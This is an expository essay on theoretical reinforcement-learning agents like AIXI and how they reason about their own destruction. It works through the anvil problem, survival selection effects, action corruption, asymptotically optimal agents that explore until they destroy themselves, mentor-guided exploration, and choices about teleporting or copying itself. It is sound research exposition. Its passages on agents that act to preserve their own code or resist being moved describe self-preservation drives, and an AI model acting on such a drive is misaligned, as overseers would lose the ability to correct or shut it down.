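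The resulting program fits the robot's whole past. In the real room, the processor computes AIXI's action and sets the voltage to match, so the voltage the program writes has always equaled the one already there. But the program would keep overwriting the voltage even after an anvil had crushed the processor. An AIXI that trusts this program therefore expects the camera to keep sending pictures and the motors to keep responding. It may even expect losing the processor to save battery power, because in the simulated room the processor draws current but contributes nothing to the robot's movements.

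AIXI's mixture also contains a more accurate program, which writes the action into a register inside the box and lets the physics carry the signal out to the cable. This program predicts that AIXI's actions will stop reaching the motors when the anvil lands. Until something interferes with the path from the register to the cable, however, every percept has the same probability under both programs, so their relative odds still depend only on their lengths.

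A few bits can decide the matter. Suppose the robot now earns a reward of 0.8 per step. The cable program predicts 0.85 after the anvil falls, thanks to the longer battery life, and the register program predicts 0 from then on. If the cable program is five bits shorter, its odds are 32 to 1, and dropping the anvil is worth

$$\frac{32}{33}\times 0.85\approx 0.824$$

which is more than 0.8, so the anvil falls. If the two programs are equally long, dropping it is worth only 0.425 and the robot leaves it alone. The break-even point is 16 to 1, or four bits. Nobody has shown which kind of program is shorter in general, and the answer could change with the choice of universal computer.

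A program that simulates plain physics has no influence on whether AIXI drops the anvil, even if it carries more weight than both of these programs. It already computes what the processor does, which is possible only if the processor runs something computable, so it needs neither AIXI's actions nor any overwriting. Because it ignores the actions, it predicts the same rewards whatever AIXI does, and so adds the same amount to the value of dropping the anvil as to the value of leaving it.

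### Can AIXI represent its own death?

So far AIXI has had a true hypothesis available but may have given it too little weight. Bensinger makes a stronger claim in his essay, a dialogue between himself and an invented defender of AIXI. He holds that AIXI implicitly treats death as the one thing that cannot happen. He is less sure what it would expect instead. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, to see it better without the gritty camera lens, or even to lift heavier objects without its clumsy robot body.

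The defender suggests including programs that halt in the mixture. Bensinger replies that a program with a rule for halting is longer than the same program without it. If the rule has never applied, it explains nothing in the agent's history, so AIXI will favour the version without it. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast. That person has learned that making toast is dangerous, but has hardly any reason to think that the next attempt will make the universe cease to exist.

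But a program with no rule for halting can still stop producing output. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment under Bensinger's essay that some programs do this by looping forever, and that standard AIXI takes such programs into account. It cannot leave them out, because no algorithm can separate the programs that always go on predicting from those that at some point stop, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its percepts end is therefore false.

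The simpler program could be one that stops producing percepts after the anvil falls or one that continues. One program might produce each percept by searching the simulated room for the processor's input register and copying its contents. Once the anvil has crushed the register, the search never finishes and the program produces no more percepts. To continue, it would need an extra rule for what to return when there is no register. A program that reads the electric field at fixed points in space needs no such rule, because it can still return numbers when those points contain only rubble.

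In the discussion under his essay, Bensinger made the milder claim that AIXI has the right hypotheses, but that they look unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. He added that even a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a prediction that the world continues without AIXI. That is true of a program that halts, but one that loops could keep simulating the room forever while returning nothing. AIXI would be indifferent between the two because it counts only the rewards it receives.

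### Missing probability as a chance of death

Programs that can get stuck are the reason why AIXI's mixture has to include environments whose probabilities add up to less than one, known as *semimeasures*. If a program gives probability 0.5 to a lit lamp and 0.3 to a dark one, and otherwise loops without returning anything, it leaves a gap of 0.2. The gap after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

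Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is natural to read this gap as the probability that the agent dies. By death they mean that no percept arrives. The agent then stops acting too, because a policy gives an action only for a history that ends in a percept. Their definition does not mention bodies or processors, so it suits a Cartesian agent.

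They show that a reward-maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state with zero reward forever. To prove it, they take any environment with gaps and build a second one that fills each gap with a "death percept", which carries a reward of 0 and, once it has appeared, repeats at every later step. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the second only adds terms multiplied by zero to the value. An agent can therefore take its death into account even though its formula has no term for death.

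In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses between two actions at each step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. With a discount factor of 1/2, always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 would have value 2 if it were safe. But the agent receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on, which lowers the value to 2/3 and makes action 1 the better choice.

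The fixed zero has an odd consequence. Ordinarily, adding the same number to every reward makes no difference to what an agent does, because every policy's value shifts by that number. The value of being dead, however, stays at zero. In the two-action example, lowering both rewards by the same amount reverses the agent's preference:

| Subtracted from each reward | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
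|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 |

The agent's preference switches while both rewards are still positive. In the last row, the agent receives a negative reward for each step it survives, and it prefers the risky action partly because that action may end those negative rewards.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that already knows its environment, never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once if no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such a fatal action whenever one is available. The usual convention of rewards between 0 and 1 therefore makes death the worst possible outcome, while rewards between −1 and 0 would make it the best. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that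 an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, but they concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

Hutter has since become more cautious about interpreting the gap as a chance of death, which the argument so far depends on. He and Wyeth write that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. A program may stop predicting because it is a poor program, even though the world continues as before. They offer another interpretation, in which the gap represents complete ignorance of what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and, if it is pessimistic, plans for the worst one.

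If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst future is zero reward for ever, so a pessimist of this kind values every policy just as an agent expecting death would. In the two-action example, though, the smallest possible reward is 1. The pessimist assumes that it will still receive at least 1 per step after the gap, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 to it, and it prefers the action that the other agent avoids. Lowering all the rewards would not change its mind either, since the worst case moves down with them. The switch between self-preservation and suicide therefore depends on reading the gap as death. (Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism.)

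In the anvil problem, the robot has a reason to leave the anvil alone only if the gap is larger for dropping it than for other actions. Martin and colleagues prove no theorem that guarantees this. AIXI's mixture includes programs that get stuck for reasons unrelated to anvils, and these may contribute as much to the gap when the robot waves as when it crushes its processor.

### Ten presses of a button

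An agent can't correct a bad estimate of its chance of dying the way it corrects its other mistakes, because it can observe that it survived but not that it died. The same problem arises with the lever that might switch an agent off.

Take a robot with a button and two hypotheses about it, which start at even odds. On one the button is safe, and on the other each press kills the robot half the time. Nothing else distinguishes them. Surviving a press has probability 1 if the button is safe and 1/2 if it is deadly, so each press that the robot survives doubles the odds in favour of safety. After ten presses the odds are

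$$\frac{1}{1}\times\left(\frac{1}{1/2}\right)^{10}=2^{10}=1024$$

to 1. The robot gave its first press a 25% chance of killing it. It gives the eleventh about 0.05%.

Martin and colleagues prove this in general. For any risky environment they define a safe twin by dividing the probabilities of the possible percepts by their sum at each step, so that they add up to one. The twin is the same world with the deaths taken out. Every time the agent survives a step that carried some risk, the odds shift towards the twin, and they never shift back. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along its actual history, even if the true risk never falls. (This second result describes what happens in the limit, so it matters only to agents that live long enough. If every step carries the same risk, the probability of living for ever is zero. The step-by-step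 result applies to short lives too.)

This looks like a fallacy, but the survivor is reasoning correctly. Imagine 2,048 robots, half with safe buttons and half with deadly ones, and suppose the deaths fall exactly as often as expected. After ten presses, all 1,024 robots with safe buttons are still running, along with one of the others. Of the 1,025 survivors, 1,024 have safe buttons, so odds of 1024 to 1 are exactly right for a robot that finds itself among them. (The sum is different if a copy of the robot carries on elsewhere after each death.)

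A robot can learn from its own survival, even though it could not have observed its own destruction. Before the first press, it could calculate its probability of reaching an eleventh, which was 1 under one hypothesis and 1/1024 under the other. Reaching the eleventh press is therefore evidence for the hypothesis under which it was certain, just as it would be for an engineer watching through a window.

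Unlike the robot, the engineer can record the robot's death, which would tell him for certain that the button was deadly. Before the first press he gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2. With probability 3/4 he will see the robot survive and lower his estimate to 1/3, and with probability 1/4 he will see it die and raise his estimate to 1. His expected estimate is still 1/2, as it should be. The robot can only ever make the update to 1/3.

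Each of the 1,023 robots that died therefore had a record with no evidence against its button. Half of the robots with deadly buttons died on the first press, when they still gave even odds that the button was safe. The one that died on the tenth press was by then giving odds of 512 to 1 in favour of safety. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, since an agent can learn only from histories in which it stayed alive.

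The robot can still be cautious, because when it plans a press it counts the possibility of dying, initially 25%, even though it could never record having died. If a press brings little reward, the robot will leave the button alone. But this caution comes entirely from the weight it gave the deadly hypothesis before its first press. Each press it survives can only lower that weight, so if the weight was too small to begin with, surviving more presses won't correct it.

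### What is left of the anvil argument

An agent that avoids a danger also learns nothing about it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is harmless and the other takes the agent over a cliff to certain death. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about the cliff, so it learns, as they put it, that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The agent with the dogmatic prior likewise got no evidence about leaving its chair.

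They add that AIXI will never jump, but their proof that an agent avoids certain death covers AIμ, which knows what the cliff does. AIXI has to rely on the weights it gives its hypotheses. Bensinger raises the possibility that it will suspect a large reward at the bottom, and if it gives that hypothesis enough weight, it jumps. The same calculation applies to the anvil. Two AIXIs may have the same experiences and update on them without error, yet one loses its processor because it gives too much weight to the cable program, while the other gives enough to the register program to keep its processor.

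Yudkowsky and Bensinger's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, and it may well avoid whatever it predicts will cause that. But it is not guaranteed to connect this end with damage to one particular box, and its experience while the box is intact may not help it do so.

An anvil may also merely dent the processor, so that the robot keeps acting but confuses left with right. AIXI's formula can't represent this, because it assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. But an environment could imitate the effect by ignoring AIXI's actions after the blow and returning the percepts that a confused robot would get. AIXI would then correctly expect to lose reward, but would attribute the loss to something like a stranger taking over its limbs. Ring and Orseau represent such damage directly. In their setting, the environment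 can rewrite the agent's program, and the agent takes into account whatever program it will then be running when it plans. Under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent in this setting acts exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

Bensinger saw the fact that people do not drop anvils on their heads as a sign that an agent could do better than AIXI. Cyan, a commenter on the same essay, replied that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that kind of mistake if their parents had not watched over them. Bensinger accepted the point, and wrote that his criticism of AIXI is very wrong if AIXI starts without a concept of death but eventually develops one.

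## Can an agent learn in time that its body is fragile?

An agent that starts without a concept of death has to acquire one before its first fatal accident. Several replies to the anvil problem describe how it might do so through experiences that warn it but leave it running.

### Watching its own hardware

Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed it with him, reports that Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching itself act through its own camera. Similarly, someone writing on paper can see both the words and the hand holding the pen. AIXI has no hypotheses about how it chooses its actions, but it must predict what it will see when it acts, and good predictions require an accurate model of the arm, the motors and the cable. Wyeth says the only thing this model might leave out is the part of the hardware that produces and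 stores the actions.

That part is inside the steel box, and opening the box would not help much. Bensinger imagines a scanner that reports the state of each transistor to the agent. He argues that AIXI could learn to predict these reports and still be confident that no damage to the transistors would corrupt its memories. The cable program and the register program both simulate the inside of the box, so they predict the same reports.

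An agent could learn more by losing part of its hardware and continuing to run. In the discussion under Bensinger's essay, a reader proposed an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Each time an accident destroys a machine, the agent stops receiving pictures from that place and can no longer act there. After a few losses, the simplest program that fits them will probably predict that destroying any remaining machine would have the same effect. AIXI still wouldn't know that its thinking happens in the machines, but it would expect to lose the rewards they bring in if they were destroyed, and that would give it enough reason to protect them.

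Hutter also argues that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly managed well. Critics reply that these people felt pain when their bodies were injured.

### Pain and early lessons

A designer can give AIXI something like pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect a blow or too much heat. The designer decides where to put the sensors, and AIXI learns which situations set them off. It doesn't need to understand what a body is to do this, and it may learn long before it has an accurate model of what the sensors protect. Humans also rely on pain to avoid injury. One participant in the forum discussions noted that people who cannot feel pain may jump off a roof to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic and they lose the leg.

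The defender in Bensinger's dialogue points out that AIXI would also generalise well from pain. After eight dangerous objects that hurt as it approached them, it would predict that the ninth will hurt too. Bensinger objects that AIXI would be learning to avoid the pain, so it might still walk into danger when it expects no pain. Suppose a person presses a button to punish the robot whenever it nears a cliff. AIXI will see the hand move towards the button and suspect, correctly, that approaching the cliff won't hurt once the person has left. It may confirm this by walking to the edge. Sensors built into the robot don't depend on anyone watching, but they have to give their warning in time, and a pressure sensor on the steel box registers nothing while the anvil still hangs from its rope.

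Engineers can also stage a harmless version of the accident by disconnecting the processor from the motor cable for a second while the robot sends a command. The cable program predicts that the arm will still move, and the register program predicts that it won't. If each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, one command that fails to move the arm cuts the odds in favour of the cable program by a factor of 19, from 32:1 to about 1.7:1. Dropping the anvil is then worth only about 0.53, less than the 0.8 the robot gets by leaving it alone.

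The robot can learn this lesson because its history contains the command it chose. Other accidents change the choice before it enters the history, and AIXI may draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### When tampering changes the choice

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. Plain AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth calls the general problem *action corruption*, where interference with an agent's processor makes it take an action other than the one it would have chosen.

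After such an accident, the history contains an action that AIXI's policy would not have produced. Theorists call this kind of history *off-policy*. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest value does not settle what the agent should do next. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether electrodes in its processor could teach AIXI that its thinking is physical. They eventually found they had been assuming different rules for off-policy histories.

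Under one rule, the agent accepts the recorded actions as its own choices and does the best it can from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a foolish friend. The player has seen which buttons the friend pressed and what happened on the screen, and knows that the friend played badly, but bad play is not evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, the agent learns nothing about its processor from the bad actions that radiation caused.

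The other rule has the agent ignore the record of its actions and recompute what it would have chosen. If AIXI breaks ties between equally good actions in some consistent way, its percepts determine its choices. It can compute its first choice, $a^*_1$, from the empty history. From that choice and the first percept it can compute the second, and so on:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

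At each step, the agent takes the action that AIXI would take after this reconstructed history, regardless of what its processor actually sent to the motors. Wyeth credits the idea to himself and Hutter and now calls the agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

The two rules lead to different beliefs if the agent can see itself. Suppose AIXI would have chosen to move its left arm, but radiation changed the command and the camera shows the right arm moving. An agent that accepts its record notices nothing odd, because the record also says "right". The recomputing agent has to explain why choosing "left" moved the right arm, and it can look for an explanation only in its environment.

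Wyeth proves an equivalence that makes this precise. Let $a_t$ be the action the agent chooses and $a'_t$ the one its processor sends out. A corruption function $f(a'_t\mid h'_{t-1},a_t)$ gives the probability of each $a'_t$, where $h'_{t-1}$ is the true record of percepts and of actions sent out. If $\mu$ is the true environment, we can define a second environment, $\mu_f$, which first corrupts the actions it receives and then responds as $\mu$ would:

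$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid h'_{i-1},a_i)$$

Write $P^{\pi}_{\nu}(e_{1:t})$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in environment $\nu$, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the recomputing policy with a corrupted processor. The theorem is

$$P^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}(e_{1:t})=P^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}(e_{1:t})$$

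A recomputing agent with a damaged processor is as likely to receive any given series of percepts as an undamaged AIXI playing with a faulty controller. Given the same percepts, both agents make the same choices $a^*_1,\dots,a^*_t$, because neither uses a record of how the corruption changed them. Each possible replacement of those choices has the same probability for both agents, and $\mu$ responds to the replacements, so the percepts have the same probabilities too.

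Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same value. Wyeth takes the result to mean that the recomputing agent deals optimally with any corruption that a computer could simulate. But "optimally" can only mean "as well as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$", and AIXI may do badly there if its prior weights are unlucky.

### Six touches of a probe

Suppose engineers want to teach a recomputing robot to protect its steel box. While the robot is choosing which arm to move, the engineers sometimes touch its processor with a probe that makes it output "left" or "right" at random. The arms follow the processor's output in all but one of every twenty movements.

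The robot's first hypothesis is that the box has nothing to do with the robot's movements, so the camera should show the arm it chose 95% of the time, whether or not the probe is touching the box. Its second hypothesis is that anything that disturbs the box disturbs the movements, so the camera should show the chosen arm only half of the time during a touch. The second hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, so the initial odds are 1024 to 1 against it. As before, the robot earns 0.8 per step. After crushing the box, it expects to earn 0.85 per step if the box doesn't matter and 0 if it does. At these odds, crushing the box has an expected value of 0.849 per step, so the robot would do it.

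The engineers touch the processor six times, and on three of those occasions the wrong arm moves. Each wrong movement is ten times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first, and each right movement is about half as probable. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis become

$$\frac{1}{1024}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{3}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{3}\approx\frac{1}{7}$$

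The robot still thinks the box probably doesn't matter. But crushing it is now worth only $\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.85\approx 0.74$, so the robot leaves the anvil alone. After twelve touches and six wrong movements, the odds would be about 21 to 1 that the box matters.

An agent that accepts its record draws the opposite conclusion from the same six touches. Each time, its record contains the action the processor sent out, and the camera shows the matching arm. Under the second hypothesis it would expect about three matches, but it counts six, so its odds against that hypothesis rise from 1024:1 to about 48,000:1.

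The recomputing robot still has to infer from the probe's effects what the anvil would do. A third hypothesis is that only this probe disturbs its movements. This fits the six touches exactly as well as the second hypothesis, so more touches can't change their relative odds. If the third hypothesis starts out more than 16 times as likely as the second, the robot crushes its box. The engineers should therefore vary their methods, for instance by heating the processor or lowering its voltage.

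Wyeth's argument relies on simplicity. An agent that has already learned the physics of the outside world needs few extra bits to apply it to the processor, and the same physics suggests that an anvil would interfere with the processor permanently. He would have engineers teach the agent this before they give it powerful motors. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Even if the robot learns that physics explains its processor, Wyeth expects it not to conclude that its choices never have any effect. Physics also explains what the robot does when nobody is tampering, but AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from the physics of its processor, partly because no program in its mixture can contain AIXI. The agent can recompute its choices exactly, so as long as nobody interferes, the hypothesis that they control the arm makes better predictions than the hypothesis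 that the agent is only watching.

### What Wyeth leaves open

Wyeth's case assumes a very good physical approximation of AIXI, and any real machine would sometimes choose something other than $a^*$. If the machine later gained computing power, it might recompute its past, find its earlier choices poor, and classify them as corrupted. It could then conclude that still more computing power would protect it from corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen.

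This agent also can't learn about its processor except from interference that affects how well it acts. A person can look at other people's brains and infer that her own thoughts depend on one. Wyeth suspects that the agent could not infer from the existence of computers that it might be running on one, though he isn't certain and knows of no case where this inability would do harm.

Wyeth adds that the agent seems unable to do *anthropic reasoning*, or reasoning about which observer one is and what follows from that. With a probe, the agent can discover which of two boxes affects the arm it sees. But suppose both boxes run the same program and receive the same percepts. Each environment $\mu_f$ responds to one series of choices from outside, so none corresponds to the hypothesis "I am the computation in the box on the left". Wyeth doesn't know whether this limitation would cause problems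 in practice or is only a philosophical objection.

Some redesigns go further and have the agent predict its own actions, as in the joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyse. But an agent that doubts its own future choices can be too cautious. Wyeth describes an excellent swimmer that stays on its island because it might choose to sink once it is in the water.

### Mistakes without a second chance

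Some participants in the forum debates think that the anvil problem has little to do with how an agent represents itself. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake, because at first it doesn't know what is fatal. A robot that fully understands that it is a machine in the world can still walk onto thin ice. On this view, the remedy is prior knowledge of what is harmful, just as people know that losing a finger would be bad without having lost one.

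Bensinger replied that no living person has experienced death, yet people learn to avoid it by watching others die and concluding that the same would happen to them. An AIXI that trusts the cable program can't make full use of this evidence. It could watch a hundred robots stop moving under anvils and still regard itself as an exception, because its own commands enter the simulated room from outside. Self-representation therefore helps an agent learn from the deaths of others, but it doesn't help against a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

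Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an *ergodic* environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so no error is fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and asked what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly.

### Why thorough exploration ends in ruin

Their theorem concerns agents with a particular guarantee. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

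$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{t-1})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{t-1})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value that any policy could have after the same history. The comparison always starts from the agent's present position. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no way out counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better there. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds, since it requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it still can.

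The theorem also needs a condition on the true environment $\mu$, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and with probability 1 the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{t-1})<1$$

Roughly, the world never offers nearly perfect rewards for ever. Single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often.

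Finally, they call an event *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps encountering a type of situation from which it could bring the event about. A program must be able to recognise these situations from the history, and there must be a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that following the policy for $k$ steps from any such situation would cause the event with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

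Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. One such event is the destruction of the agent. An asymptotically optimal robot will therefore destroy itself unless its opportunities to do so run out. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because in the real world this would mean a great loss of ability. Even a pen, they note, gives a person the means. (The word is too strong for one particular danger. If somebody carts the anvil away for good, being crushed by it becomes inaccessible, and the robot may be none the worse.)

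To see why the theorem holds, suppose the robot can swing an anvil on a rope over its steel box, each swing has at least a 1% chance of breaking the rope, and the robot swings the anvil ten times and then never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh swing, then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing in the robot's experience can rule this environment out. If the robot were in it, it would forgo a value of 1 at every later opportunity to swing, and by the No Heaven assumption the gap between 1 and the value it gets would not shrink to zero. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do well in every computable environment, including this one, so it must swing again.

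The same argument applies after any finite number of swings. Cohen and colleagues extend it to every computable policy and every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. The robot's chance of surviving is at most 37% for 100 swings and about 0.004% for 1,000, and it approaches zero as the swings continue. The invented heaven is the counterpart of the Hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the agent stayed in its chair for ever because of a threat it never tested.

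A weaker guarantee doesn't protect the agent either. A policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if its shortfall vanishes on average over time. Under such a policy, every event either happens or stops being accessible from situations that make up a lasting share of all steps.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something all the time. An agent with the strong guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

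The researchers leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem covers any event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives. They note that either definition may be too broad, because some theories of personal identity imply that an agent survives if it has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show how it can stop exploring, using a simplified agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action has a prior probability of 1/2 of giving 0 forever. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability that it gives 1 from the start is 1/4. Trying it once at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5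 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries it again, even if it would have started giving 1 at step 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world, although it protects AIXI only from dangers that it already suspects.

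### What a mentor changes

A mentor can do the exploring instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which either chooses the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does, or lets a mentor choose. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. It measures learning by how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would change.

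They prove two results, assuming that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy, that its initial uncertainty is a finite number of bits, and that it discounts the future in the ordinary way. First, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Second, in the long run Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The mentor does not have to be an expert, and Mentee may outperform it.

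The researchers tested a simplified version on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The task suited the method because the traps never moved and the mentor knew where they all were.

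Mentee is as safe as its mentor when it explores, but it has no such protection when it pursues reward. If it trusts the cable program, it may drop the anvil during one of those reward-seeking steps. The guarantee about its value would still hold after the accident, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over the same crushed processor.

Watching the mentor avoid the anvil would not prevent this, because Mentee's equations treat its beliefs about the mentor and its beliefs about the environment as independent. If the mentor walks around the anvil every day, Mentee learns that the mentor does so but doesn't infer that the anvil is dangerous. Letting a human supervisor veto actions would be safer, provided she recognised the danger. Cohen and colleagues warn that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are too complicated or unfamiliar to occur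 to them, so people would not know to forbid them.

They compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to arrange their child's surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Similarly, a mentor who wants Mentee to leave the anvil alone would have to let it experience something milder, such as an arm that stops responding while the processor is disconnected.

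## What does an agent choose when it knows that an action will move or copy it?

AIμ knows the true environment from the start, so it needs no mentor and doesn't have to learn which arm is its own or what an anvil would do to its processor. If engineers offer to teleport it, it knows what their machine will do to every body involved and what reward each robot will receive afterwards. But it can't decide whether to accept until someone specifies which of those rewards count as its own.

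Laurent Orseau studied this decision in two companion papers. One introduces the multi-slot framework. In the other, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), he asks what an AI with unlimited computing power would do if it could transfer or copy itself to another machine. Nobody can yet teleport a person, but Orseau points out that engineers can already move a running program and its memory between two identical robot bodies.

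### Robots in slots

Orseau's framework allows at most one agent in each slot, and the environment can copy or delete agents at every step. A copy starts with the entire memory of the agent it came from, then receives its own percepts.

Agents in different slots cannot affect one another. This restriction leaves out much of what could happen between two copies, such as a dispute over ownership of their house, but it avoids the grain of truth problem. To learn how other agents behave, an agent needs a true hypothesis about them in its mixture. No environment in AIXI's mixture can contain an AIXI, so two AIXIs that interacted would each lack a true hypothesis about the other. If copies never interact, an agent has to predict only its own future percepts, although there may be several streams of them.

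### Whose future counts?

AIμ's formula, like AIXI's, adds up rewards along a single history, so Orseau notes that AIμ cannot be applied directly to a world with many slots. Its designer first has to define what the agent's future is.

Orseau lists eight candidate definitions, which are easiest to compare with an example. Suppose a robot runs in slot 2, and tonight the environment will copy it to slot 3 while leaving it running in slot 2. Slot 1 holds an unrelated robot. Slot 4 holds a copy of our robot that engineers made last year. Slot 5 holds a robot from another factory whose memory happens to match our robot's exactly.

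| Our robot's future is the future of | Slots that count tomorrow |
|---|---|
| slot 1 only | 1 |
| the slot it is in now | 2 |
| a growing number of slots | for instance 1 and 2, then 1 to 3 the day after |
| its first copy only | 2 or 3, whichever the environment lists first |
| all its copies, with some weighting | 2 and 3 |
| every agent with a common ancestor | 2, 3 and 4 |
| every agent with the same memory content | 2, 3 and 5 |
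| every agent with a particular pattern in its memory | any slot whose robot has the pattern |

If nobody has ever moved or copied a robot, counting the rewards in its slot gives the same total as counting the rewards of its copies. An observer who has watched it for years may therefore not know which definition its designers used.

### Two versions of AIμ

Orseau works out what two agents would choose. The copy-centred AIμ values the futures of all its direct copies equally, including any that stays in the old slot. The slot-centred AIμ values only what happens in one particular slot.

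In his conference talk he gave these definitions in words and deliberately used no equations. One way to write the copy-centred value is

$$V_{\text{copy}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i+\gamma V_i\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of direct copies that exist after the agent's action, $r_i$ is the reward that copy $i$ receives next, and $V_i$ is the value of carrying on from that copy's position. Once the environment deletes a copy, its value is zero. The slot-centred value needs no average:

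$$V_{\text{slot}}=\mathbb{E}\left[r_s+\gamma V_s\right]$$

where $r_s$ is the reward received in slot $s$, or zero if the slot is empty. When there is only one robot and it stays where it is, both formulas reduce to the ordinary value. (They leave out the rescaling factor $1-\gamma$, which does not affect any choice.)

### Cut and paste

In cut-and-paste teleportation, a robot runs in one body while an identical body stands by with an empty memory. The teleporter stops the robot's processes, transfers them and its whole memory to the second body, and erases the first body's memory. The second body then continues where the first left off. At each step, the robot can stay in its current body for a reward of $R'$ or move to the other for a reward of $R$.

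The copy-centred agent has exactly one successor whichever action it takes, so $n=1$. Always moving is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ and always staying is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent moves exactly when $R > R'$. If the reward for staying is 1, a reward of 1.01 for moving is enough, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$.

The slot-centred agent never moves, however large the reward $R$ for moving. Moving would empty its slot, and $R$ would go to a robot in a different slot, so the agent values moving at zero. It values staying at $R'/(1-\gamma)$, which is greater than zero as long as $R'$ is positive.

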